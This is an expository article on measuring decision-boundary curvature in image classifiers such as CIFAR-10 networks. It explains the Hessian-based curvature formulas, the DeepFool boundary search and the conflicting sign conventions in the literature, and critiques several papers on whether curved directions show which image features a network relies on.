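# Decision boundary curvature in image classifiers as a measure of the input directions a network relies on

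## What does it mean for a decision boundary to curve in image space?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". For more than a decade, the program has usually been a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants are learned from labelled examples. The network labels every possible picture, even noise, so it divides the space of all pictures into regions, one for each label. Decision boundaries are the surfaces between those regions. Near a photograph, they bend strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most. Since 2017, several research groups have measured this bending to learn which aspects of a picture a network uses. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, went furthest by proposing that the strongly bent directions are the features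 a network uses to classify pictures.

### Images as points

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Research in this area usually uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Those numbers are the coordinates of a single point in a 3,072-dimensional space called image space. A direction in that space is itself a picture, a pattern of pixel changes that one can add to a photograph or subtract from it. Jetley and colleagues found one direction that looks like faint diamond striping. When they added a little of it to a photograph of a deer, the network classified it as a frog.

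The network computes a class score, or logit, for each class and assigns the image to the class with the highest score. (A last step turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.) For a given image, let F be the score of its assigned class minus the score of one rival class. F is positive at the image. The decision boundary between the two classes is the set of all points where F is zero, so that the classes tie. Ten classes make 45 pairs and so 45 of these surfaces, but each surface affects the network's answer only where no third class outscores both.

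CIFAR-10's image space has 3,072 dimensions, and the condition F = 0 removes one, so a boundary in it has 3,071. At each point on the boundary, the gradient ∇F, which lists how fast F changes with each pixel value, is perpendicular to the surface and points to the side where the image's own class scores higher. This is the normal direction. Directions perpendicular to it are tangent directions, and a very short step along one leaves F almost exactly at zero.

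### Where the idea arose

Researchers became interested in these surfaces because networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to alter the network's answer. For ordinary networks, these changes can be too faint for a person to see. The smallest one runs from the image to the closest point of the boundary, so its length is the image's shortest margin. It meets the boundary at a right angle, because a path that met it at a slant could be shortened.

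Yet random noise has to be far larger to change the same networks' answers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, explained this difference geometrically. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise along its normal moves the image closer to it. In d dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1/√d of its length along any given line, so random noise has to be roughly √d times as long as the adversarial perturbation to change the answer. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 55. It falls to about 10 if an attacker can choose any direction within a random subspace containing 1% of the dimensions. This scaling can fail when the boundary curves, so the theorem for general classifiers required an upper limit on curvature.

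Curvature became the main subject a year later. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that alters the network's answer on most images. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) found that a model with flat boundaries could not fully explain how small these perturbations are. They proved that small ones must exist if the boundary bends towards most images along the same few directions. In a companion study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) examined the bent directions and concluded that the network had "implicitly learned to curve the decision boundary" along them. If training produces these bends, they may show which directions the network has learned to rely on, as well as where it is vulnerable.

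### Curvature along a direction

At a point on the boundary, the plane containing the normal and a tangent direction v cuts the boundary in a smooth curve. The curvature of this curve at the point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. A tighter bend has a smaller circle and therefore a larger curvature, while a straight line has curvature zero.

A formula gives the same number without any drawing. Let H be the Hessian of F, the table of its second derivatives, which records how each entry of the gradient changes as each pixel value changes. For a tangent direction v of length one,

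κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

where ‖∇F‖ is the length of the gradient. To see why, take a short step of length t from the boundary point along v. The gradient contributes nothing, because v is tangent, and F changes by ½t²vᵀHv. If that change is negative, the step has ended in the rival's territory. The way back to the boundary leads along the normal towards the image's side, over a distance of about ½κt². So the boundary has left its tangent plane and come towards the image, and κ is positive. If the change in F is positive, the boundary has fallen away from the image and κ is negative.

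Dividing by ‖∇F‖ keeps the curvature from depending on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the boundary where it was but makes both the Hessian and the gradient ten times larger, so their quotient does not change.

Under the formula, curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image under study and negative where it bends away. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign convention. For example, the wall of a railway tunnel bends round a person inside, so its curvature across the tunnel is positive. Along the tunnel the wall is straight, so its curvature is zero. Viewed from a point in the earth outside, the same wall bends away, and its curvature across the tunnel is negative. The sign of a curvature therefore means little unless we know which side of the boundary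 the image is on.

The directions across and along the tunnel are also its principal directions. In general, the first principal direction at a boundary point is the tangent direction with the largest κ. Each later one has the largest κ among the tangent directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. The values of κ in these directions are the principal curvatures. Paiton and colleagues liken the procedure to principal component analysis, which sorts the directions in a set of data by how much the data vary along them. For a CIFAR-10 network, each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures, and the curvature in any other tangent direction is a weighted average of them.

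All of this assumes a smooth boundary, which many networks do not have. They use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their boundaries are made of flat pieces joined at creases. As Jetley and colleagues point out, the curvature of such a boundary is zero on the flat pieces and undefined at the creases. Researchers therefore estimate curvature by comparing gradients at points a small distance apart, which in effect smooths the creases.

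### An example in four coordinates

Suppose an image has only four pixel values, x₁ to x₄, and the network's score difference is

F = 1 − x₃ − ¼x₁² + ¼x₂²

The image under study is at the origin, where F = 1, so its own class scores one point higher. The boundary is the surface x₃ = 1 − ¼x₁² + ¼x₂², a saddle with the same shape at every x₄. Its closest point to the image is (0, 0, 1, 0), at a distance of 1.

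At that point the gradient is (0, 0, −1, 0). Its length is 1 and it points straight back at the image. The normal direction is therefore x₃, and x₁, x₂ and x₄ are tangent. The Hessian has −½ and +½ in the first two places on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the formula gives:

| Direction | Curvature | Shape of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +0.5 | bends towards the image |
| x₂ | −0.5 | bends away from the image |
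| x₄ | 0 | straight; F does not contain x₄ |
| x₃ | none | this is the normal direction |

A curvature of +0.5 means that the circle that best fits the boundary at this point has radius 2 and contains the image. The radius could not be smaller than 1, because a boundary that bent more tightly towards the image would pass closer to it somewhere else, and (0, 0, 1, 0) would no longer be the closest point. Paiton and colleagues note that the same limit applies to real networks. At the closest boundary point, positive curvature cannot exceed one divided by that point's distance from the image.

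Near the image, x₃ matters most, even though it has no curvature. A step of 1 along x₃ reaches the boundary. Along x₁ it takes a step of 2, in either direction, and no step along x₂ or x₄ reaches it. Ranking the coordinates by curvature would put x₁ and x₂ at the top and leave out x₃, because curvature is defined only for tangent directions.

The direction halfway between x₁ and x₂ has zero curvature, as x₄ does, but only because the +0.5 and the −0.5 cancel. A flat direction may therefore be one that the network does not use, or it may be a blend of two directions that the network uses in opposite ways. The average of the three principal curvatures is also zero, even though the surface is bent.

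### Opposite signs in the literature

The sign of a curvature depends on whether the rival class's score is subtracted from that of the image's own class or the other way around, and on whether the Hessian is given a minus sign. Papers differ on both choices. Reversing one flips the sign of every curvature, and reversing both leaves it unchanged. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues defined curvature through the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, which gives a quantity without a sign. Curvatures from later papers need to be converted to a common sign convention before they can be compared.

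| Work | Score difference | Formula | Positive means bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues, 2017 | own minus rival | +vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖ | away from the image |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017 | rival minus own, by implication | +vᵀHv, not divided in the experiments | towards the image |
| Jetley and colleagues, 2018 | rival minus own | +vᵀHv, not divided | towards the image |
| Paiton and colleagues, 2026 | own minus rival | −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖ | towards the image |

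The two papers that don't divide by ‖∇F‖ report values that depend on the scale of the network's scores, so readers can compare the signs of those values with other results, but not the magnitudes. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, a 2025 paper on problems with two labels, uses another sign convention. It counts curvature as positive when the boundary bends towards the region with the positive label, regardless of which side the example is on.

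Some papers are also inconsistent about the sign of the curvature. In the 2017 study by Fawzi and colleagues, the text reports a negative average curvature near natural images, but a table reports a positive average curvature at 97% of the boundary points near natural images in one network and 94% in another. The study's algorithm for detecting perturbed images also subtracts the scores in the reverse of the order used in its definitions. The results would be consistent if the table follows the definitions and the text follows the algorithm. Both would then describe a boundary that, on average, bends away from the image. This is an inference from the formulas, and the paper does not confirm it. The conference version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), has a footnote that relates the sign to the normal and the position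 of the image, but it keeps the old formula.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make a smaller slip. In the main text, the predicted class changes where their approximation to F is zero or less, but in the proof it changes where the approximation is zero or more. The proof's condition is correct because their gradient points from the image towards the boundary, which means F must increase in that direction. With any of these results, it is safer to work out from the formula which way the surface bends than to rely on the words "positive" and "negative".

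### Relying on a direction

The claim examined here is that a network relies on the directions of strong curvature to classify images. In the strong version put forward by Jetley and colleagues, the network uses these directions in general, on natural images as well as attacked ones, and the size of the curvature in each direction is the weight the network gives it. They concluded that one should be able to discard the flat directions "without any noticeable change in the network's class predictions".

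Testing this requires a definition of "relies" that does not mention curvature. Any image can be split into a component along a chosen direction and a remainder at a right angle to it. A network relies on the direction to the degree that its answers on natural images depend on that component. One way to measure this is deletion, which sets the component to its average value in every test image, leaves the remainder unchanged, and counts how many answers change. Another is retention, used by Jetley and colleagues, which keeps only the components along a chosen set of directions, removes everything else, and measures how much accuracy remains.

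The deletion and retention tests can disagree. If two directions carry the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, even though keeping either one alone would be enough for the right answer. Retention therefore shows that a set of directions is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

The definition mentions natural images because reliance depends on them as well as on the network, whereas curvature is a property of the network alone. Suppose that in the four-coordinate example x₁ stays within 0.1 of zero in every real picture. The term ¼x₁² is then at most 0.0025, and deleting x₁ would change the answer only for pictures that were almost exactly tied. If x₁ ranges over ±4, the term reaches 4, and deleting x₁ would change many answers. The boundary's curvature along x₁ is +0.5 in both cases. A network can also rely heavily on a direction along which the boundary has no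 curvature, as it does on x₃ if real pictures vary along it by a unit or two. A linear classifier is the extreme case, because its boundaries are flat everywhere and it relies on its normal directions for every answer.

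## How is the curvature of a trained network's boundary measured?

To calculate the curvature κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖, we need a point on the boundary and the gradient and Hessian of F at that point. In the four-coordinate example, we can get all three from the equation for F. Researchers can't solve F = 0 by hand for a trained network, so they search for a boundary point and estimate the derivatives numerically. Their methods differ, and some of the differences affect which directions they measure as strongly curved.

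### Reaching the boundary

The usual tool for the search is DeepFool, an algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in *DeepFool* (2015) to measure how small a change can alter a network's answer. It treats the network as if it were linear. If F were linear, the boundary would be flat, its distance from an image x would be F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖, and the shortest way there would run straight down the gradient. DeepFool computes this distance for every rival class, picks the nearest rival and moves the image to

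x − F(x)∇F(x) / ‖∇F(x)‖²

Because F is not linear, the step usually lands a little short of the boundary or a little beyond it. DeepFool recomputes the gradients and steps again until the label changes. The update formulas in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) are the same, except that they subtract the scores in the reverse order.

With the same F = 1 − x₃ − ¼x₁² + ¼x₂², the algorithm can instead start from an image at (1, 0, 0, 0), where F is 0.75 and the gradient is (−½, 0, −1, 0). One step leads to (1.3, 0, 0.6, 0), where F is −0.0225, so the label has changed and the algorithm stops. It has moved the image by 0.671, while the closest boundary point is 0.647 from the start. The endpoint lies slightly past the boundary, and repeatedly halving the last step would bring it back.

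DeepFool finds the closest boundary point exactly for a linear classifier. For neural networks, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) classes it as a heuristic, with no guarantee that the perturbation it finds is the smallest possible. This affects curvature measurements less than distance measurements, because the formula still gives the true curvature at a boundary point that is not quite the closest one.

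Jetley and colleagues needed a modified version of DeepFool because they wanted a separate set of directions for each class. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), DeepFool cannot aim for a class of the user's choice. Jetley and colleagues therefore started from images that the network assigned to other classes and pushed each one towards the chosen class. For CIFAR-10, this means ten analyses, one per class, instead of 45, one per pair of classes. However, the chosen class is often not the nearest, which makes the path longer. The path may also end where a third class outscores both the original and chosen classes, so that F is zero but the network's answer does not change.

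Paiton and colleagues replaced DeepFool with a general-purpose optimiser that keeps every pixel value within its permitted range. The optimiser finds the shortest perturbation of an image, then repeatedly searches for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found. They collected 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Some earlier methods built perpendicular directions and then clipped any out-of-range pixels, which changes the directions. When Paiton and colleagues checked one of these methods on 100 images of handwritten digits, they found no pair of directions that was still exactly perpendicular.

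Fawzi and colleagues skip the search in their algorithm for detecting perturbed images. They assume the boundary is close to the image and evaluate the formula at the image itself. This gives the curvature of the surface through the image on which F is constant, which can differ from the boundary's curvature. If the surfaces of constant F are concentric spheres and the image lies halfway between the centre and the boundary, the surface through the image has half the boundary's radius and therefore twice its curvature.

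### Curvature without the full Hessian

The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in larger collections, it has about 23 billion, which would fill some 90 gigabytes. Researchers never build this table, because they only need to know what it does to one vector at a time. The Hessian records how the gradient changes, so comparing the gradient at two nearby points gives its product with v:

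Hv ≈ [∇F(z + hv) − ∇F(z)] / h

Here z is the boundary point and h is a small step. Computing each gradient takes one run of backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training. In the four-coordinate example, the gradient at (0, 0, 1, 0) is (0, 0, −1, 0). After a step of 0.1 along x₁, it is (−0.05, 0, −1, 0). Dividing the change in the gradient by 0.1 gives (−0.5, 0, 0, 0), the first column of the Hessian.

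Next comes the projection onto the tangent space. Let n be the gradient divided by its own length, so that n is the normal direction with length one. To remove the normal part of any vector w, subtract (n·w)n from it. The matrix that does this is P = I − nnᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Applying P before and after the multiplication by H, and dividing by minus the gradient's length, gives

S = −PHP / ‖∇F‖

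For a unit tangent vector v, vᵀSv equals κ(v). The eigenvectors of S are the directions that S scales without turning, and the eigenvalues are the scaling factors. Apart from the normal, which S sends to zero, the eigenvectors are the principal directions and their eigenvalues are the principal curvatures.

A simple procedure finds the leading eigenvector using only products of S with vectors. It multiplies a random vector by S, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication enlarges the component along the most strongly curved direction more than any other component, so the vector turns towards that direction. To find the next eigenvector, the procedure removes the first one and starts again. Jetley and colleagues gave their products to `eigs`, a MATLAB routine that finds the eigenvectors more efficiently.

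The mean of the principal curvatures is enough to tell whether the boundary bends mostly towards an image or mostly away from it. Fawzi and colleagues estimate this mean without computing eigenvectors, by averaging vᵀSv over random directions v in the whole image space. A random direction in d dimensions has, on average, 1/d of its squared length along each axis, so the average equals the sum of the principal curvatures divided by d. Fawzi and colleagues print d − 1, the number of principal curvatures, instead of the exact d. The difference is 0.03% for CIFAR-10 and never changes the sign of the mean.

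Sampling noise is a bigger concern. If the boundary curves in only one direction, most random vectors have almost none of their length along that direction, and a few have much more. The typical error from one vector is about 140% of the mean, and averaging over about 200 vectors reduces it to 10%. Getting the sign right takes even more vectors where positive and negative curvatures nearly cancel.

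### Why the projection and the division matter

Many different sets of class scores produce the same labels. Suppose someone multiplies all of a network's scores by a positive quantity g that varies smoothly from picture to picture. Every picture keeps the same winning class, so no boundary moves, but F becomes gF. At a boundary point, where F = 0, the product rule gives

∇(gF) = g∇F

Hessian of gF = gH + ∇g∇Fᵀ + ∇F∇gᵀ

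The gradient is g times as long as before, and the Hessian has two new terms that depend on g and are unrelated to the boundary. For a tangent direction v, both terms contribute a multiple of ∇F·v, which is zero. So vᵀHv and the gradient's length both become g times as large, and dividing one by the other gives the same curvature as before. The result would depend on the size of g if it weren't divided by the gradient's length. Projecting onto the tangent directions removes the new terms, which can otherwise change the measured directions of curvature as well as its values.

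For example, we can multiply F in the four-coordinate case by e^x₁. This factor is 1 at (0, 0, 1, 0), so even the gradient there stays the same, but the Hessian gains an entry of −1 linking x₁ with x₃, the normal direction. The largest eigenvalue of −H rises from 0.5 to 1.28, and its eigenvector tilts 38 degrees from x₁ towards the normal. Projecting the Hessian restores +0.5 along x₁ and −0.5 along x₂.

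Away from the boundary, multiplying F by a positive function g can change the curvature the formula gives, because F is not zero there and the formula gains a further term, F times the Hessian of g. For example, multiplying F by 1 + x₂² changes the curvature along x₂ computed at the image, the origin, from −0.5 to −2.5, although the boundary has not moved and its curvature at (0, 0, 1, 0) is still −0.5. The shortcut in the detection algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues is therefore sensitive to how a network scales its scores.

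### Combining the measurements from many images

A principal direction belongs to one boundary point and may not lie in the tangent space at another, so describing a network's curved directions in general requires combining results from many images. Fawzi and colleagues computed S separately at each boundary point. They took the directions of largest curvature near 100 training images as the columns of a matrix and applied a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly the columns share them. They then tested the top-ranked directions near 1,000 images not used in the selection, using the ratio of the size of the curvature along each direction to its size along random ones, in which the gradient's length cancels.

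In their 2017 analysis of universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues projected the Hessian at each of 100 boundary points, averaged the projected matrices without dividing by the gradient's length, and kept the leading eigenvectors of the mean. Jetley and colleagues simplified this method further by leaving out the projection.

Averaging curvature across images and merging the images' lists of directions can give different results. Suppose the boundary has a curvature of +2 along some direction near half of the images and −2 near the other half. The mean is zero, so the direction looks flat. A singular value decomposition ignores sign, so it would rank the same direction near the top if the merged lists include strong negative curvature as well as positive. Averaging without dividing by the gradient's length also gives more weight to images where the gradient is longer. If the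 gradient is ten times as long at one boundary point as at another and the boundary bends equally at both, the first point counts ten times as much.

Jetley and colleagues say they dropped the projection to avoid extra computation and complexity. But projecting adds little computation. It takes two extra inner products per image, a few thousand multiplications each, while every Hessian-vector product already requires running the network. Without the projection, their directions are not guaranteed to lie along the boundary. Some may lean towards the normals, along which a small step changes the score difference fastest. Such a direction could matter for classification because of its slope rather than its curvature, and the ranking would not distinguish the two.

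Paiton and colleagues analysed each boundary point separately instead of merging images. They used 50 images and ten directions per image, and compared the resulting lists of curvatures. They calculate curvature from the shape operator, the matrix that describes how the normal turns as one moves along a surface. To compute this matrix, they write one coordinate of the boundary near a point as a function of the other n − 1. The first and second derivatives of this function follow from those of F, and they determine the curvatures.

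This calculation divides by the slope of F along the height coordinate, so it fails numerically if that slope is close to zero. Paiton and colleagues therefore recommend rotating the coordinates first. If the height axis points along ∇F, the landscape is level at that point and most of the terms vanish, leaving −H/‖∇F‖ on the other n − 1 axes. This is the same projected and divided Hessian as before, without the row and column for the normal.

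They also restrict the shape operator to a chosen subspace, such as the span of their ten shortest perturbations. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the restricted operator is QSQᵀ, which is a ten-by-ten matrix for ten directions. Its eigenvalues are the extreme curvatures within the subspace, so they lie within the range of curvatures for the whole boundary. They can then compare the subspace of short perturbations with a random subspace of the same size.

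| Work | Boundary point | Projection | Division by ‖∇F‖ | Combination across images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues, 2017 | closest to the image | yes | yes | singular value decomposition of the directions |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017 | closest to the image | yes | no | mean of the projected Hessians |
| Jetley and colleagues, 2018 | nearest found towards a chosen class | no | no | mean Hessian for each class |
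| Paiton and colleagues, 2026 | nearest found in each of several perpendicular directions | built in | yes | none |

### Are the earlier formulas wrong?

Paiton and colleagues argue that projecting the Hessian does not give the correct curvature of a decision boundary, and they call their own solution "uniquely correct". Their main evidence is a test on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1/r, up to sign, for a sphere of radius r. They defined each sphere as the surface on which F(x) = xᵀx equals r², then computed the average error of two earlier formulas in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions.

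Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) gave one of the formulas in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. They studied untrained networks with random constants, and found boundary points by starting from random inputs and reducing the square of the score function to zero. Their formula, the projected Hessian divided by the gradient's length, is the same as S except for the sign convention.

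The formula is easy to check by hand on a sphere of radius r, where the Hessian is 2I and the gradient has length 2r, so the result is P/r. This matrix has the eigenvalue 1/r in all n − 1 tangent directions, which is correct, and the eigenvalue 0 along the normal. Counting that zero as a principal curvature produces an error of 1/r in one of the n eigenvalues, or 1/(nr) on average. With r = 0.1, the average error is 5.0 in two dimensions, 2.0 in five and 1.0 in ten. These values equal the errors that Paiton and colleagues published, and the results for r = 1 and r = 10 also match.

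So the whole error comes from the extra eigenvalue, which Poole and colleagues never counted. They state that a boundary in N dimensions has N − 1 principal curvatures, and Fawzi and colleagues likewise specify the nonzero eigenvalues. The derivation by Paiton and colleagues includes the same expression, the Hessian on tangent vectors divided by the gradient's length. They concede that the earlier studies may have used the right curvature for their own purposes. They consider this hard to verify without a full derivation, but on the sphere it takes a few lines.

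The other formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis, is flawed as printed. It uses the projection I − ∇F∇Fᵀ without scaling the gradient to length 1, and Fawzi and colleagues print the same expression. The curvature along any tangent direction still comes out right, because tangent vectors have zero inner product with ∇F and the projection leaves them unchanged. But it removes the normal part of a vector only if the gradient happens to have length 1. If the gradient has length 10, the projection multiplies the normal part by −99. On a network's boundary, this could put directions with a large normal part at the top of the list. The programs behind the published results may not contain the flaw, since authors sometimes write ∇F for the vector of length 1, as Poole and colleagues do explicitly.

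The flaw does not account for the errors that Paiton and colleagues report for this formula either. In two dimensions the numbers are:

| Radius | Published error | Error from the formula as printed | Error from subtracting ‖∇F‖² from every entry of I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 24 | 4.0 | 24 |
| 10 | 31,000 | 7,960 | 31,920 |

The last column matches all nine published values, including those for five and ten dimensions, if the published values were cut off after two digits instead of rounded. A program would produce these values if it multiplied the gradient and its transpose in the wrong order, giving the single number ∇Fᵀ∇F instead of the matrix ∇F∇Fᵀ that the formula requires. The numbers therefore suggest, but do not prove, that the test did not evaluate the formula in the thesis.

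A sphere is also a weak test of the new method because it can't reveal an error in the printed formula for the landscape's second derivatives. The entry for coordinates i and j should combine the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂xₙ∂xⱼ with the slope along i, and ∂²F/∂xₙ∂xᵢ with the slope along j, but the formula uses ∂²F/∂xₙ∂xⱼ both times. On a sphere all these mixed derivatives are zero, so the error has no effect. Paiton and colleagues report that their program also gave correct results for other known functions, so the error may be only a misprint.

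### Boundaries made of flat pieces

On the creased boundary of a ReLU network, a finite-difference estimate of curvature is zero if there is no crease between z and z + hv. If there is a crease, the gradient jumps by a fixed amount, which is then divided by h. A smaller step, the usual remedy for an inaccurate finite difference, therefore makes this estimate larger and less accurate.

The measured curvature depends on the step length, as a polygon shows. A regular polygon with 100 sides can approximate a circle of radius 1, whose curvature is 1. Each side is about 0.063 long, and the direction turns by about 0.063 radians at each corner. A step of 0.5 along the edge passes about eight corners and turns by about 0.5 radians, which gives a curvature of about 1. A step of 0.001 usually passes no corner and gives 0, but about one time in 63 it passes a corner and gives 63. The average of these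 short-step results over many starting points is still 1, but no single one is close to 1.

The step length h thus sets the scale of the measurement, so two groups could report different curvatures for the same ReLU network and both be correct. Jetley and colleagues give no step length in their description of the method. A step comparable to the image's margin would be sensible, since the question is usually how the boundary bends over the distances that adversarial perturbations cover.

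The alternative is to build a smooth network. Poole and colleagues used the S-shaped function tanh in place of ReLU. Paiton and colleagues trained their curvature networks from scratch with ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative number x with eˣ − 1. They found that using ELU had little effect on accuracy, with or without adversarial perturbations. They describe ELU as twice differentiable, which is true everywhere except at zero, where its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0. The jump is harmless in practice, because a network's internal values are almost never exactly zero. However, the curvature measured in an ELU network may differ from that of a ReLU network trained on the same pictures. Paiton and colleagues leave networks with creases to future work.

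### Measuring without second derivatives

SplineCam (Humayun et al., 2023) traces a ReLU network's boundary exactly, instead of smoothing it, within a two-dimensional slice of image space that the user selects. The boundary in that slice is a chain of straight segments, so one can measure the angles between them without choosing a step length. However, a slice that contains the normal shows the bending along only one tangent direction, and a CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 independent tangent directions at every point.

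Another approach measures the boundary's size. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the volume of the layer of points within a distance ε of the boundary. For small ε, this volume is about 2ε times the boundary's area, or the equivalent of area in higher dimensions. They draw 100,000 random points from a region of image space, try to change the label at each one with a quick attack of size ε, and count the successes. The attack sometimes misses a boundary within ε of the point, so in principle the estimate is a lower bound. The method needs no second derivatives and works on ReLU networks, and the number of random points it requires does not grow with the number of dimensions.

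The quick attack changes every pixel by the same amount, so Burfitt and colleagues measure ε as the largest change to any pixel, whereas the theory uses Euclidean distance. They justify this with a theorem that the ratio of Euclidean distance to largest pixel change is nearly constant for flat boundaries at random angles in high dimensions. The theorem gives a ratio near 0.8, which cannot be right because Euclidean distance is never smaller than the largest pixel change. The ratio should be about 44 for CIFAR-10, but it is still nearly constant, so comparisons between networks still hold.

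They used the method to study dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off part of the network at each step. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the volume near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best accuracy on new images. The volume in the regions between classes mostly rose as the dropout rate increased. In fully connected networks, which don't use the arrangement of the pixels, the pattern varied across datasets.

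Curvature enters this picture only as a correction. A formula that the mathematician Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives the volume of the layer as

V(ε) = 2ε (k₀ + k₂ε²/3 + …)

where k₀ is the size of the boundary and k₂ adds up the products of all pairs of principal curvatures over the whole boundary. Burfitt and colleagues chose ε small enough for the k₂ term not to matter, and they suggest measuring curvature from larger values of ε in future work. Such a measurement would yield a single number for a whole region, with no directions. It would also miss some curved surfaces entirely. The wall of a railway tunnel curves in only one direction, so every product of two curvatures is zero and k₂ is too. The layer around it has the same volume as the layer around a flat wall of equal area, because the space it gains on the outside exactly offsets the space it loses on the inside.

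For networks trained on handwritten digits, the volume near the training images grew faster than in proportion to ε. Burfitt and colleagues attribute this to curvature, but a flat boundary could have the same effect. They sampled small cubes around the images, and when a flat boundary cuts off only a corner of a cube, there is more room on the side facing the image than on the side facing the corner. As the layer thickens, it gains more on the image's side than it loses on the corner's side, so its volume grows faster than in proportion to ε.

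## How much of the boundary is curved, and do images share the curved directions?

A decision boundary can be strongly curved before training. Poole and colleagues showed this with their untrained tanh networks, which had 1,000 units per layer. They put a linear classifier on the last layer, so the boundary is flat in the space of that layer's outputs. In input space, the boundary is the set of all points that the layers map to this flat boundary, and it can be curved. When they traced the boundary back through the layers, the four largest and four smallest principal curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers.

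The growth depends on the size of the random constants. Poole and colleagues made them large enough that two nearby inputs move apart as they pass through the network. With their settings, their formula gives a stretching factor of about 1.5 per layer. If a layer magnified everything by 1.5, a boundary that followed a circle of radius 1.5 after the layer would follow a circle of radius 1 before it, so its curvature would be 1.5 times as large before the layer. But the real layers stretch unevenly, and the tanh function adds more bending.

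These networks were never trained, so their curved directions cannot be learned features. A few strongly curved directions in a trained network are therefore weak evidence of learning unless an untrained network of the same design lacks them. Poole and colleagues suggested using random networks as this kind of baseline.

### The curvature profile near photographs

Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of trained networks' decision boundaries near real photographs. They used two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), and 1,000 validation images, which the networks had not seen in training. Both networks are modest by later standards. Moosavi Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019), which includes this study, describes a LeNet with two convolutional and three fully connected layers that classified 78.4%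 of test images correctly.

Fawzi and colleagues averaged the principal curvatures at the closest boundary points over the 1,000 images. In both networks, the large majority were approximately zero. The rest were clearly positive or negative, skewed towards negative values. The curvatures range from about −0.04 to 0.02 on the plot in the thesis.

Fawzi and colleagues set no threshold for calling a direction curved, so they give no count more exact than "very few". The curvature values also depend on the units of brightness, because curvature is one divided by a length. A curvature of 0.04 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 would be 10.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. The shape of the curvature profile is the same on either scale.

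The profile explains what Moosavi Dezfooli calls a seeming paradox. Networks tolerate random noise about as well as they would if their boundaries were nearly flat, yet universal perturbations are small, which suggests strong curvature. Both can be true if the boundary curves along only a few directions, because random noise has only a small component along them.

Lines between photographs also suggest that class regions have long, nearly straight stretches. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they mixed two images with the same predicted label in random proportions, the mixture kept that label about 80% of the time. Mixtures of five or more images usually lost it. When the straight line between two images left the region, a search algorithm found a detour within it for every pair they tried,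 even when one of the two was random noise that they had altered to receive the label.

In the conference version, Fawzi and colleagues add that the paths were on average only 0.01% longer than the straight line. They checked each path at closely spaced points, so a gap is unlikely but possible. The regions therefore seem to be connected but not convex.

### Why the lean is away from the image

It is unclear from the 2017 preprint whether the curvatures lean towards positive or negative values, because its text and table contradict each other. The conference version and the thesis both keep the statement that they lean towards negative values. The earlier suggestion that the boundary mostly bends away from the image also fits what one would expect from geometry.

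A boundary could bend equally in both directions overall and still bend away from most images at the points closest to them. Similarly, the point on a corrugated wall closest to a distant viewer is on a ridge, and the wall falls away on both sides of it. The limit on curvature at the closest point also applies only to bending towards the image. At least part of the lean may therefore come from measuring at the closest points rather than from anything the network learned.

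### Directions from 100 images, tested on others

An average profile can't show whether the boundary curves in the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues tested this by taking the shared directions they had extracted from 100 training images and measuring the curvature along them near 1,000 unseen images. For LeNet, the ratio of this curvature to the curvature along random directions was well above one for the leading shared directions, so the boundary was also curved along them near the unseen images.

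The curvature along a random direction averages over all the principal curvatures, most of which are near zero, so it is easy to exceed. If 200 directions held all of the boundary's curvature, in equal amounts and with the same sign, each would have a ratio of 3,072/200, or about 15. With mixed signs the ratio would be higher, because positive and negative curvatures partly cancel along a random direction. The plot of the average ratios covers the first 500 directions on a scale that ends at 12. The ratios are good evidence that images share curved directions, but the shared directions need not be the most curved ones near any particular image.

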